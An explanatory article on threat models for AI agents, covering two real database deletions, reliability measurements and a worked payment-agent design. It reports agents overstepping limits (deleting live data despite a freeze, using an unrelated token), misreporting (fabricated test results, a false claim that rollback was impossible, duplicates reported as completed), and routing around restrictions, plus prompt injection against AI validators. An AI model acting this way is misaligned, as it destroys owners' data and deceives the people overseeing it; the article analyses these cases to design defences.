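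Some measures help against only one cause. Testing new machines can find defects but cannot prevent later attacks, and in one group of Google servers it found only 12 percent of the defective machines before use. Nvidia sells ways to divide or reserve a GPU so that two customers never share a memory bank. This rules out the attacker that GPUHammer assumes, but it would not have helped with the seven bad servers at Meta.

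## Agents that cause damage with no attacker

An AI agent can destroy data that its owner wants to keep even when its hardware works, nobody has tampered with its model and no stranger has sent it instructions. In July 2025, for example, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's programming agent when it deleted his live database.

The agent could run commands on the live database, and it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies although Lemkin had told it to stop making changes. Fortune (2025) reported that a "code and action freeze" was in force, which should have prevented any change to live systems. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to show every proposed change before making it. The commands still ran, so the freeze evidently did not remove the agent's permissions. A threat model should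 not count such instructions as constraints, because they limit a language model only when the model follows them.

According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data, and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described rolling back an app, including its database, to an earlier version. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, but he tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data, according to Vanlightly's blog. If he had relied on the agent's claim, he might have lost the data permanently.

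### A staging task that reached live data

Almost everything known about the Replit deletion comes from Lemkin's posts. After a similar deletion in April 2026, both the hosting company and its customer, PocketOS, published accounts. PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

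On Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. It tried to fix a problem with login credentials by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It sent the delete request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds, apparently erasing the backups too.

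Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could delete anything. Abdelwahab confirms in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited at all, but Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a single workspace, project or environment. He concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. As he describes them, these tokens limit where a program can act but not what it can do there, so a token for the live environment alone could presumably still have deleted the live database.

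The agent's rules prohibited guessing. They also prohibited running destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked. The second rule did not cover deleting a storage volume, which is not a git command. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible, but the Replit agent's claim about the rollback shows that statements an agent writes after the event can be false, so a log of the agent's commands is better evidence.

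Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. More than 30 hours later, Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover the data. PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and Crane was helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway then restored the database. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps copies at another site in case of disaster, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

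Each company has a reason to blame the other, but they agree that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's software treated it like any other valid request. A list of the access Crane meant to give the agent would have left out the live database, so a threat model has to list everything the agent can reach, including passwords and tokens in files it can read.

### Running the same task five times

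*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, measures how often agents fail, which two deletions do not show. It uses twelve metrics in four dimensions, with methods adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare or count |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, kinds of action, order of actions, and resources used when the agent repeats a task |
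| Robustness | Success with and without technical faults, changed data formats, and rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence against its results, in three ways |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The version in the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The same team sent NIST an earlier summary in March, Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which reports 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The agents worked on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24 of τ-bench's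 original 50 airline tasks.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, Rabanser and colleagues switched off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so the remaining differences came from sources such as rounding and the load on the provider's servers. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the consistency of its outcome is

*(2p − 1)².*

An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1 for outcome consistency, and so does one that fails all five times, because its owner knows what to expect. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. All the models had low outcome consistency. Smaller models often did as well as or better than larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to approach a task.

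The reply to NIST gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts. This inconsistency looks like a quality problem, since an honest customer may be refused by chance, but it also lets a dishonest customer get around the refund policy by asking repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one approval in three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. The customer needs no knowledge of the model and no clever wording.

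### Timeouts and rephrased requests

Rabanser and colleagues also injected faults into the tools the agents used, with a probability of 0.2. Some calls to other software failed or timed out, and some logins were rejected. The fault robustness score is the agent's success rate with these faults divided by its rate without them, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1, and they also handled reordered data fields and changed date formats well.

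Many agents could work around a broken tool but could not reliably handle a reworded request. In the test, another model wrote five versions of each instruction with the same meaning, much as one customer might ask to "cancel my subscription" and another to "end my plan". Some agents lost much more accuracy than others, and the newest models were generally only modestly better.

The tests covered only some of the faults that occur in practice. Rabanser and colleagues also explicitly excluded adversarial attacks, so the scores do not measure how an agent would cope with timeouts or wordings that an attacker chose.

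The PocketOS deletion is also a reason to interpret high fault-robustness scores carefully. An agent scores well by finishing tasks despite faults, for instance by trying again or finding another way. The PocketOS agent hit a login problem and looked for another way, which led it to the token. If it had stopped and asked Crane, a test that counted only finished tasks would have recorded a failure.

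Harm enters the study through a separate safety score:

*safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation).*

Another language model judges whether the agent broke a rule and rates the severity as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Suppose one agent breaks a rule in 4 percent of tasks, always with the lowest severity, and another in 1 percent, always with the highest. Both score 0.99, although only the second may be deleting databases. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare disasters. On the airline tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and severe ones were rare.

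Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. These results come from two benchmarks and one way of connecting each model to its tools, so a different setup might change them. Still, they suggest that owners should not expect reliability to improve as much as accuracy.

How reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person checks its work before it takes effect. The reply to NIST lists coding assistants among the systems whose work is checked, and estimates that agents working alone in critical infrastructure would need success rates of 99.9 to 99.999 percent. Both deletions involved coding agents, but nobody reviewed the commands that did the damage. An owner therefore needs to know which of an agent's actions take effect without review, because the type of product is a poor guide to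 how reliable the agent must be.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (September 2026) keeps the four dimensions of the Princeton metrics and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or have a memory. Recoverability determined how both deletions ended. Replit's rollback and Railway's offsite copies did not change the agents' behaviour, but they turned what could have been permanent losses into interruptions.

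### Whether an accident is a threat

People who write threat models disagree about whether to include failures like these. Vassilev and colleagues left them out of NIST's 2025 taxonomy. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation included them in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which listed three classes of security risk: attacks through data, including prompt injection and poisoning; models with deliberately planted backdoors; and models that nobody has compromised but that may still threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity.

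NIST's examples of the third class are models that pursue the wrong objective or satisfy the letter of a goal while missing its purpose. The Princeton team argued for a wider reading, in which an agent can be a security risk even without a wrong objective, because it may behave differently each time. They called unreliable behaviour a security vulnerability "even absent adversaries".

Anthropic (2026), in its own reply, traced the gap through several of NIST's documents. One guide to handling security incidents gives seven examples, each beginning with an attacker, and defines an incident partly by the absence of lawful authority. But an agent can do harm with permissions its user gave it. For instance, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the messages that fit both descriptions, and the agent deletes every message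 that fits either. Anthropic considers each of NIST's boundaries reasonable on its own, but concludes that together they leave out the agent itself. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in how NIST defines their failures, but anyone can check its reading of the documents.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-5, reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these concerns hold back adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. In its own summary of the replies, the Technology Policy Institute (2026) found that the most common request, made by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. These findings don't settle whether accidents belong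 in the same document as attacks, because someone can want new guidance for agents and still want accidents covered separately.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) presents a threat model for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Four of the five "adversary capabilities" it lists involve an adversary: planting text that the agent will read, controlling one of its tools, influencing the code it writes, and misusing it as an insider. The fifth, "benign failure", covers harm caused by a model error or a feedback loop, with no adversary.

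The fifth entry is about attacks, but it is included here because its defences also cover an agent's own mistakes. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker who gets hostile text into an agent can choose everything the agent does next, and places the controls outside the model. One sample policy forbids agents to delete running software or reduce it to zero copies. It applies to every request made under an agent's identity, so it would stop both a hijacked agent and a mistaken one. The reasoning is sensible, but Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how many attacks or errors the framework stops, or how much it slows the agents down.

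### The case for one list and the case for two

The best reason to include accidents in a threat model is that access alone can be enough to cause damage. The PocketOS deletion required a valid token and a delete request. An attacker could have sent the same request, and the car rental firms would still have been without their bookings on Saturday morning. The owner often will not know at first whether a deletion was an accident or an attack, and the backup has to work in either case.

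A dangerous design can also pass a threat model that lists only attackers. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, allows an agent to access and change sensitive systems without a person's approval, provided it reads no untrustworthy input. Neither account of the deletions mentions hostile text. If there was none, both agents could have satisfied the rule when they deleted the databases. The rule is still a good defence against prompt injection, but an owner who relied on it alone would have found nothing wrong.

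One argument for listing attacks and accidents separately is that their probabilities must be estimated differently. A company can measure how often its agent issues a destructive command by mistake and plan its backups accordingly, but that rate does not apply to an outsider who has found a log message that triggers the command. If one table ranks both risks by probability, a reader may assign the attack a low probability too, perhaps because it has not happened yet. NIST's taxonomy avoids this mistake by classifying only attacks.

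The other objection is that agents can fail in so many ways that a threat model listing them all would be too long for readers to see what to defend against first. Rescorla and Korver wanted a threat model to exclude things explicitly. Accidents also have their own specialists and standards. The Princeton team's reply cites a car industry standard for cars that are unsafe even when every component works as designed, and another standard that ties the permitted rate of dangerous failures to their consequences. These standards could cover agents without any change to the meaning of "threat".

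The two sides disagree more about where to document the work than about the work itself. The Princeton team itself measured reliability without any attackers, then presented the results to NIST as a security matter. Keeping separate documents risks leaving nobody responsible for the agent. Security staff look for intruders and operations staff look for failing servers, so both may overlook an agent with a valid token.

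### Testing a middle rule

A compromise is to list only the disturbances that can break the same promise the adversaries could break. For PocketOS, the promise might be that no customer data is permanently lost unless the owner has ordered its deletion.

| Disturbance | Listed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the live database by mistake | Yes | The data is gone unless a separate copy exists |
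| A disk fails | Yes | The effect is the same |
| The agent wrongly reports that recovery is impossible | Yes | The owner may give up on data that still exists |
| The agent gives up after a timeout | Usually no | The data is unaffected unless a change is half finished |
| The agent writes a clumsy summary | No | The data is unaffected |

The rule works well here because it keeps the list short and still includes the false report, which an analyst thinking only about deletions would probably miss. But what belongs on the list depends heavily on how the promises are worded. Both deletions broke the promise that the live database would stay available, but in the end neither broke the promise that data would not be permanently lost. Under the availability promise, even a brief crash belongs on the list.

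The rule is less useful for broad promises. If an assistant's owner promises that it will do only what the user intends, any model error can break the promise, so the rule excludes almost nothing. The owner can narrow the promise, or group the disturbances by effect instead of cause. For example, the entry "the agent sends any request that its credentials allow" could cover a misunderstanding, a planted backdoor, a hostile email and a flipped bit in the model's weights.

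Applying the rule also requires knowing what can break the promise. Before 24 April, Crane could have decided in good faith that an agent working in staging with a token for web domains could not touch live data. The rule would then have excluded the event that occurred. An analyst should check the permissions, ideally by testing them on a disposable system, before deciding what to leave out.

The rule does not cover how to treat an entry once it is on the list. The security contract answers the objection about arithmetic by applying probability only to the disturbances in D, not to the adversary's strategies in S. An accident moves from D to S when somebody learns to cause it. For example, the refund agent's inconsistency belongs in D if customers ask only once, but it moves to S if they can keep asking until the agent approves.

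### The model as an actor

In 2026, developers disclosed tests in which their own models had reached external systems, so a threat model may need to list the model itself as an actor. In one sense it already is one, because programs count as actors. It is harder to decide whether to treat its harmful actions as disturbances that occur at some rate or as the choices of an adversary.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, calls an agent that pursues the wrong objective with legitimate access a "synthetic insider threat". Defences at the edge of a network would not stop such an agent, because its access is authorised. The comparison with an insider is useful for thinking about access, but it is less convincing as a description of the two deletions, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that either agent had an objective of its own. Railway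 blames an interpretation of the task that drifted from the user's request.

Unlike a stray particle that flips a bit, an agent blocked by a restriction may find another way to finish its task. A failure rate measured before the owner added the restriction may therefore no longer apply afterwards. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without access to email that finds it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another agent, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budgets and offer letters. Neither agent has to be hostile to do this.

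A cautious threat model can treat the AI model both ways. For routine mistakes, such as wrong refunds, the owner can measure the error rate, set a limit on it, and measure again whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change. For actions the owner could not undo, it is safer to use the strict form of the contract, which requires the promise to hold for every request the agent can send, whatever the cause. PocketOS would have failed that test before the agent started work, because the agent could send a request that immediately deleted the live database.

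## An agent that makes payments: a complete threat model

A company that sends money to the wrong account may never get it back, so an agent that makes payments needs a contract that holds for every request it can send. The company in this example is invented, but the faults and most of the defences come from published work. Its agent reads the invoices that suppliers send by email, matches each one with an order and prepares a payment request. A manager approves or rejects the request. When the invoice is due, the agent tells a payment provider to transfer the money and then marks the invoice as paid.

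The contract is that each approved invoice is paid at most once, to the approved account, for the approved amount, while the approval is valid. Every payment must meet three conditions:

- An approval names the same supplier, invoice number, account and amount.
- That approval is valid when the provider accepts the payment, meaning that the manager has not withdrawn it and its seven days have not run out.
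- No other payment has the same supplier and invoice number.

An agent that never paid anyone would satisfy this contract. The company therefore also promises to pay approved invoices on time, and the two promises sometimes conflict.

The contract does not cover the manager's judgment. If the manager approves a supplier's invoice for goods it never delivered, or approves both copies of a bill the supplier sent under two numbers, the agent still meets the contract by paying. The company needs controls against false invoices, but those controls support a different guarantee.

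### Who can affect a payment

Two small programs control the agent's access to the money. The approval register stores what managers have approved. The payment gate holds the credentials for the payment provider and is the only program that can send the provider instructions. Both programs and the provider's ledger are inside the trust boundary. The agent, the incoming mail and the supplier file, which lists each supplier's account number, are outside it.

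| Actor | Influence | Knowledge | Access | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Its invoices, reminders and requests to change its account number | Its own bills, and when money arrives | The invoice mailbox | The company knows who it is and can stop buying from it |
| Outsider | Emails in a supplier's name, and traffic that overloads servers | Public information, perhaps an old invoice | The invoice mailbox and the public internet | Has no login, and every false email may alert somebody |
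| Employee | Either the supplier file or the approvals, but not both | The whole procedure, including planned maintenance | The finance system | Logs record every change under the employee's name |
| Payment provider | When instructions take effect, and what its replies say | Every payment, but not the approvals | The company's money | Its contract, auditors and regulators |
| Model | What the agent requests, when and how often | Everything the agent reads | Mail, the supplier file and requests to the gate | Cannot approve anything or contact the provider directly |

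The company treats the supplier, the outsider, any single employee and the model as adversaries. It trusts the provider's ledger because it has no defence against a provider that keeps the money, but it does not assume that the provider's replies will arrive on time or at all. Two employees could get around the division of duties if one changed an account number and the other approved the change. The threat model excludes such collusion, and the company relies on audits to catch it.

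This threat model treats the language model as an adversary, as does the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases by agents. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, and therefore classes every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The checks this requires also cover mistakes the model makes without an attacker.

### What can go wrong on the way

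| Disturbance | How it happens by chance | How someone could cause it | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The provider is busy | An outsider overloads a server | The provider pays after the approval has run out |
| Loss | A connection drops | Someone on the network discards a reply | A retry pays the invoice again |
| Duplication | Network software delivers a message twice | The model repeats a request | The provider pays twice |
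| Reordering | A withdrawal travels more slowly than a payment instruction | An employee times a request to overtake the withdrawal | The provider pays without a valid approval |
| Crash | The gate loses power just after sending an instruction | An outsider sends thousands of invoices until the gate fails | The gate forgets the payment and repeats it |
| Stale data | The agent reads a day-old copy of the supplier file | An employee restores an old copy | The money goes to the wrong account |

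As in the contract formula, each of these disturbances counts as chance only while no adversary can cause it.

### The $4,800 that went out twice

On Monday a manager approves invoice 1047 for $4,800. On Thursday the gate sends the payment instruction, and two seconds later the provider transfers the money, but its reply gets lost. The agent waits thirty seconds, reports a timeout and tries again. The provider treats the retry as a new instruction and sends another $4,800.

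A dropped connection is enough to cause this. An attacker who controls part of the network could also let the instruction through and discard the reply, even if encryption prevents them from reading either. The supplier could more easily write that the money never arrived and ask the company to send it again. An honest supplier with a slow bank might send the same message.

The obvious remedy is for the agent to check the provider's list of recent payments and resend the instruction only if the payment is missing. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works in 25,930 runs with nine recent models and six simulated services, including one for billing. The simulator made chosen requests fail in particular ways and recorded what had really happened, so a double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it. When an action had gone through and only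 the reply was missing, the six strongest models, which had instructions to do everything exactly once, nearly always checked first and repeated the action in 0.5 percent of runs. Two weaker models repeated it in 18 percent.

Checking whether a request went through before retrying it doesn't prevent a duplicate if the original is still on its way. In one set of tests, the delayed request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, and the strong models duplicated it in 56 percent of runs because they checked, found nothing and retried too early. When the network delivered a request twice, they ended up with a duplicate in 74 percent of runs, because they received no error that would have alerted them.

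Li proves that better checking cannot solve the problem. Suppose the instruction is lost in one case and delayed until tomorrow in another. In both cases, the agent sees a timeout today, then a list without the payment. To guarantee that the invoice is paid today in the first case, the agent must resend the instruction today. Because it can't distinguish the two cases, it will also resend in the second, and by tomorrow the supplier will have been paid twice, for a total of $9,600.

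Waiting works if the provider guarantees a maximum delay. With the delay fixed at 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking got 99 percent of runs right. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even an hour's wait got only 84 percent right, and the average run took 50 minutes.

The gate attaches a single-use identifier, which programmers call an idempotency key, to the instruction. The provider acts on each identifier only once, so the gate can retry any number of times without knowing whether an earlier attempt went through. If the same identifier arrives again with the same details, the provider returns the original result. If the account or amount is different, the provider rejects the instruction.

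When Li let agents attach identifiers to every action that needed them, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. In every remaining case, the agent had left the identifier off the first attempt or changed it for the retry, such as by adding "retry1" to the end. The gate must therefore create the identifier itself and ignore any that the agent supplies.

The inputs used to compute the identifier also matter. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time slot. This works if the program computes the identifier once and stores it. If the program has to recompute it after a crash, the result may differ because another agent has taken over, the account number has changed or the clock has moved into the next slot. A different identifier would cause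 the provider to pay again. For invoices, it is safer to use only the supplier and the invoice number, which stay the same.

The identifier also stops the attacks. If the supplier falsely reports that the money never came, the gate sends the old identifier and the provider replies that it has already paid. Someone who replays a recorded instruction also sends an identifier the provider has already used, so the provider does not pay again. Even if a hijacked model requests the payment a hundred times, the supplier receives the $4,800 only once.

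The defence works only while the provider keeps used identifiers. If the provider deletes them after a day, a retry on Saturday could repeat Thursday's payment, so the gate has to keep its own record and refuse late retries. A payment that bounces because the account is closed needs a new identifier, which a person should issue only after the ledger shows that the first payment failed.

Three further results from Li affect how the company should build the system around the agent:

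- Ordinary client software often retries timeouts by itself. When it did, the share of runs with exactly the right outcome fell from 72 to 50 percent, because the model never learned that anything had gone wrong.
- An incomplete check can be worse than none. Where the strong models had no way to look up what had happened, they asked a person in 87 percent of cases and produced duplicates in 13 percent. Where they could look, they relied on what they saw, and the duplicate rate was about 30 percent.
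- In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. A manager who read only the agent's reports would have had no reason to look further, so the company should compare the provider's ledger with the approvals every day.

### An account number that changed after approval

On Monday the manager also approves the account ending in 2210 for invoice 1047. On Wednesday somebody changes the account in the supplier file to one ending in 7754. On Thursday the agent looks up the supplier, finds 7754 and pays it. The approval is still valid and the amount is right, but nobody approved that account.

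An employee may have mistyped the account number while correcting an address, or the supplier may really have changed banks. Fraud is also possible. An outsider may have written in the supplier's name with "new bank details", or an employee may have entered their own account number. Neither the agent nor the gate can tell a real change from a fraudulent one, so the payment violates the contract even if the supplier did change banks and the money reaches the right company.

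The remedy is to bind the approval to exact details. The register stores the supplier, invoice number, account, amount and expiry date that the manager saw. The gate takes the payment instruction from this record and ignores any account number from the agent. If the supplier file now shows a different account, the gate holds the payment and requests a new approval from the manager. This check works without identifying who changed the file or why.

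AP2 uses the same principle. A payment mandate, a signed permission to pay, must refer to one checkout, so a thief cannot use it for another purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* adds linked receipts that the parties can use as evidence in a dispute.

Approving many invoices at once can weaken the binding. According to a published answer by the European Banking Authority, European rules require a customer's authentication of a batch of online payments to be specific to the total amount and the payees. If an invoice run followed only this rule and the manager approved a batch with $4,800 for one supplier and $300 for another, someone could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the payees. The register should therefore store every line of the batch separately.

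Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found 17 published flaws of this kind, all since repaired, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent did, even though nothing had changed since it was given. In the other five, the approval survived a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script. In a study of five models, all five usually went ahead without authority when nobody told them that an approval had changed, even if they had a tool that would have revealed the change. Prompt notices prevented nearly all of these actions for three of the models, and fewer for the other two.

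A gate can also fail by checking the details separately. Suppose the manager approves a second request for invoice 1047, with the account ending in 7754, and withdraws the approval an hour later because the email looked odd. The approval for 2210 is still valid. If the gate checks separately that the invoice has a valid approval and that a manager once approved account 7754, a payment to 7754 passes both checks even though no valid approval covers it. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling and requires one complete approval to satisfy every condition.

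The identifier and the binding also work together. Suppose the gate has sent $4,800 to account 2210 but the reply is lost, and the manager then approves account 7754 for the same invoice. If each approval had its own identifier, the provider would pay both accounts. Because the identifier comes from the invoice, the provider recognises it, finds that the account differs and rejects the second instruction.

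Binding cannot help if the false account was already in the file before Monday, because in that case the manager approved the false account. Somebody has to confirm new bank details with the supplier before the manager approves them, using a telephone number the company already had.

### The gap between check and use

In both failures, the information was correct when somebody checked it but wrong when the agent used it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Programmers have long known it from files that change after a program checks them but before it opens them.

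Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for the same flaw in AI agents. They started with the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office work, and removed the prompt-injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then read the correct sequence of tool calls for each task and marked 56 tasks as vulnerable because one call read something and a later call depended on it not having changed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this the first dedicated study of the flaw in agents and reports that later work found it in ten open-source browser agents.

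They tried three defences on an agent that ran on GPT-4o:

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Rewords the user's request to discourage plans with a gap | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 of 66 |
| State integrity monitoring | Stops risky pairs of tool calls and warns the user | Detected 25 percent of vulnerable reference sequences, and 14 percent of those the agent planned itself |
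| Tool fusing | Combines two calls into one | The average gap in chat tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The shorter gap is the clearer result, because on 66 tasks the drop in vulnerable runs amounts to about three runs, which is weak evidence that the defences prevent them. The percentages also count runs that somebody could have exploited, not how often an attack would succeed.

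The benefit of a shorter gap depends on what causes the change. Suppose a supplier changes its account once every two years on average, at a random moment. The chance of a change is about one in 240 during the three days between approval and payment, and about one in 36 million during a gap of 1.77 seconds. For accidental changes, the company should therefore worry about the three-day gap and can ignore the 1.77-second one. But an attacker's program can watch for the check and make its change just afterwards. If 0.08 seconds is too short, the attacker can try again with the next invoice.

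To close the gap, the company has to make the register confirm the approval before each payment and reserve it for that exact payment in one indivisible step. A withdrawal of the approval that arrives before this step blocks the payment. The register refuses later withdrawals until the reservation expires. Santos-Grueiro proposes such short-lived, single-use reservations for cases where one service records approvals and another carries out the action.

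A delay can still break the contract if the gate sends an instruction at 16:59, the approval ends at 17:00 and the provider processes the instruction at 17:20. The instruction needs a deadline that the provider enforces. If the provider does not offer this, the company can promise only that the gate sends instructions while the approval is valid, and it should reword the contract to say so.

A shorter validity period would also reduce the risk of paying on an outdated approval, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who have to approve too often get tired and give broad "remember my approval" permissions. Such a permission would not specify an exact account or amount, so the gate would have nothing to compare the payment against.

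### Faults and attacks in one list

Several papers from 2026 plan for accidents and attacks together, however they define a threat. In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) list both for agents that change engineering designs. The list covers faults such as duplicate jobs, outdated references and mistaken units, and attacks such as changing a request after its approval or faking a tool's success. Wang, Liu and colleagues also state what they assume the adversary cannot do, such as take over the organisation's identity system. Santos-Grueiro describes an adversary who can delay or reorder an agent's work, and adds that the defence must handle ordinary changes that happen at the same time.

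*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses a single list of failure modes for a warehouse robot and a banking agent: corruption, delay, omission, replay and "coupling abuse". It also calculates one risk score by multiplying a threat's frequency by its severity and other factors. A company can measure a rate only for accidents, so the table of disturbances above puts accidental and deliberate causes in separate columns and gives them no common score.

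The most careful list of assumptions is in Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. Their adversary may delay, duplicate, reorder and replay messages and crash components at any point. They state eleven assumptions. Nine are necessary for safety, and the other two only for the process to finish eventually. The same division suits the payment agent. To keep money from going astray, the company assumes that:

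- only the gate can send instructions to the provider
- the provider acts on each identifier at most once, and remembers it for as long as the gate may retry
- the register does not lose or alter approvals
- the clocks of the register, the gate and the provider agree to within a few seconds.

To pay on time, the company must also assume that the register and the provider will answer before the approval expires. An outsider who overloads a server can make this assumption false without affecting the other four.

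### Stopping payments by stopping a check

When the gate cannot reach the register, holding the payment keeps the money safe. If the gate pays anyway, it may act on an approval that the manager has withdrawn. Wang and colleagues prescribe holding the action whenever a system cannot read a fact it needs. Santos-Grueiro also lets missing evidence stop an action, and explicitly does not guarantee that the work will get done.

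Holding is a good response to an accidental one-hour outage, but an attacker can exploit it. An outsider could overload the register from Thursday, when invoice 1047 falls due, until Monday, when its approval expires. The invoice would then go unpaid without a break-in. If this happens to every invoice, suppliers may stop delivering, and the outsider can demand money to end the attack.

The company can reduce its dependence on the register by having the register sign each approval at the outset. The gate can then verify the account, amount and expiry date by itself, and during an outage it is only unable to check whether an approval has been withdrawn. It might still pay invoices under $5,000 during an outage to accounts it has paid before, up to a total of $20,000 a month. The limit has to be monthly rather than per outage, because someone who can cause one outage can probably cause more.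 The contract must also state this exception, since the gate may make some of these payments on withdrawn approvals.

### Servers that crash and servers that lie

If the register ran on a single server, every crash would stop payments, so the company keeps copies on several servers. It needs 2f + 1 servers in total to tolerate f that crash, and 3f + 1 to tolerate f that give false answers.

Both numbers follow from one calculation. Let n be the number of servers. The gate can wait for only n − f answers, because the other servers may never reply. Any two groups of n − f servers have at least

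*n − 2f*

members in common. Suppose one group records that the gate has paid an invoice, and the gate later asks another group. If servers can only crash, one common member is enough to pass on the record, so n must be at least 2f + 1. If f of the common members may lie, there must be at least f + 1 of them, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

With three servers, A and B might record invoice 1047 as paid while C is slow. If the gate later queries B and C, B lies, and C still has no record of the payment, both answer "unpaid". With four servers, every group has three members and any two groups share at least two, so at least one honest server in the group the gate queries has a record of the payment. The gate must also be able to recognise the honest answer, which it can do by signing each payment record so that a lying server can hide a record but not forge one.

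The calculation limits the number of faulty servers, whatever the cause of the faults. But an attacker may be able to exceed that limit more easily than random faults would. If each of four servers has an independent 1 percent chance of giving a wrong answer, two or more will do so about 0.06 percent of the time. An attacker who finds a bug in software that all four use can make them all give wrong answers.

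Copies of an AI model share its weaknesses. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), several AI validators vote on proposed changes to computer systems, and any of them may behave erratically, reason badly or be under an attacker's control. One attack the paper lists is hiding instructions in the proposal, which every validator reads. Four copies of one model might all follow those instructions, so a three-to-one vote would be weak evidence that the change is safe.

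### Waiting for a bad hour

Suppose the company decides that late payments are worse than wrong ones, and lets the gate pay whatever the agent requests while the register is down. The register is down in 1 percent of hours, and outages are independent from hour to hour. An employee has put a false account into the supplier file and can release an invoice for payment at any time. If the employee picks an hour at random, there is a 1 percent chance that the register will be down and the gate will pay without checking it.

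Although the register is just as reliable as before, an employee who can see whether it is working can wait for a failure and then attack, instead of guessing when one will happen. If the register has an independent 1 percent chance of failing each hour, the chance that it fails at least once in 100 hours is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The employee has an even chance of seeing a failure within 69 hours and a 90 percent chance within 230 hours. If failures come in clusters, 100 hours are less likely to include one, but a failure may last longer.

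The employee has to notice the failure while it lasts, so hiding the register's status from people who do not need it helps. This works better against outsiders than against employees, who notice when their own approvals do not go through and may know the maintenance schedule. Shorter outages leave less time to act. A gate that holds payments during an outage prevents this attack completely, but someone could still stop payments by overloading the register.

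### A test for each row

Each row of the two tables should have a test that could show the contract failing. The tester should judge the result from the provider's ledger, because agents often report duplicates as successes. Li pairs failures that look identical to the agent, such as a timeout after a payment and a timeout without one, so that an agent cannot pass both by luck. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects ten kinds of fault, including slow tools, endless loops and corrupted output, and also runs every input once without a fault for comparison. The company needs fault-free runs too, because a gate that refused every payment would pass most of the tests below.

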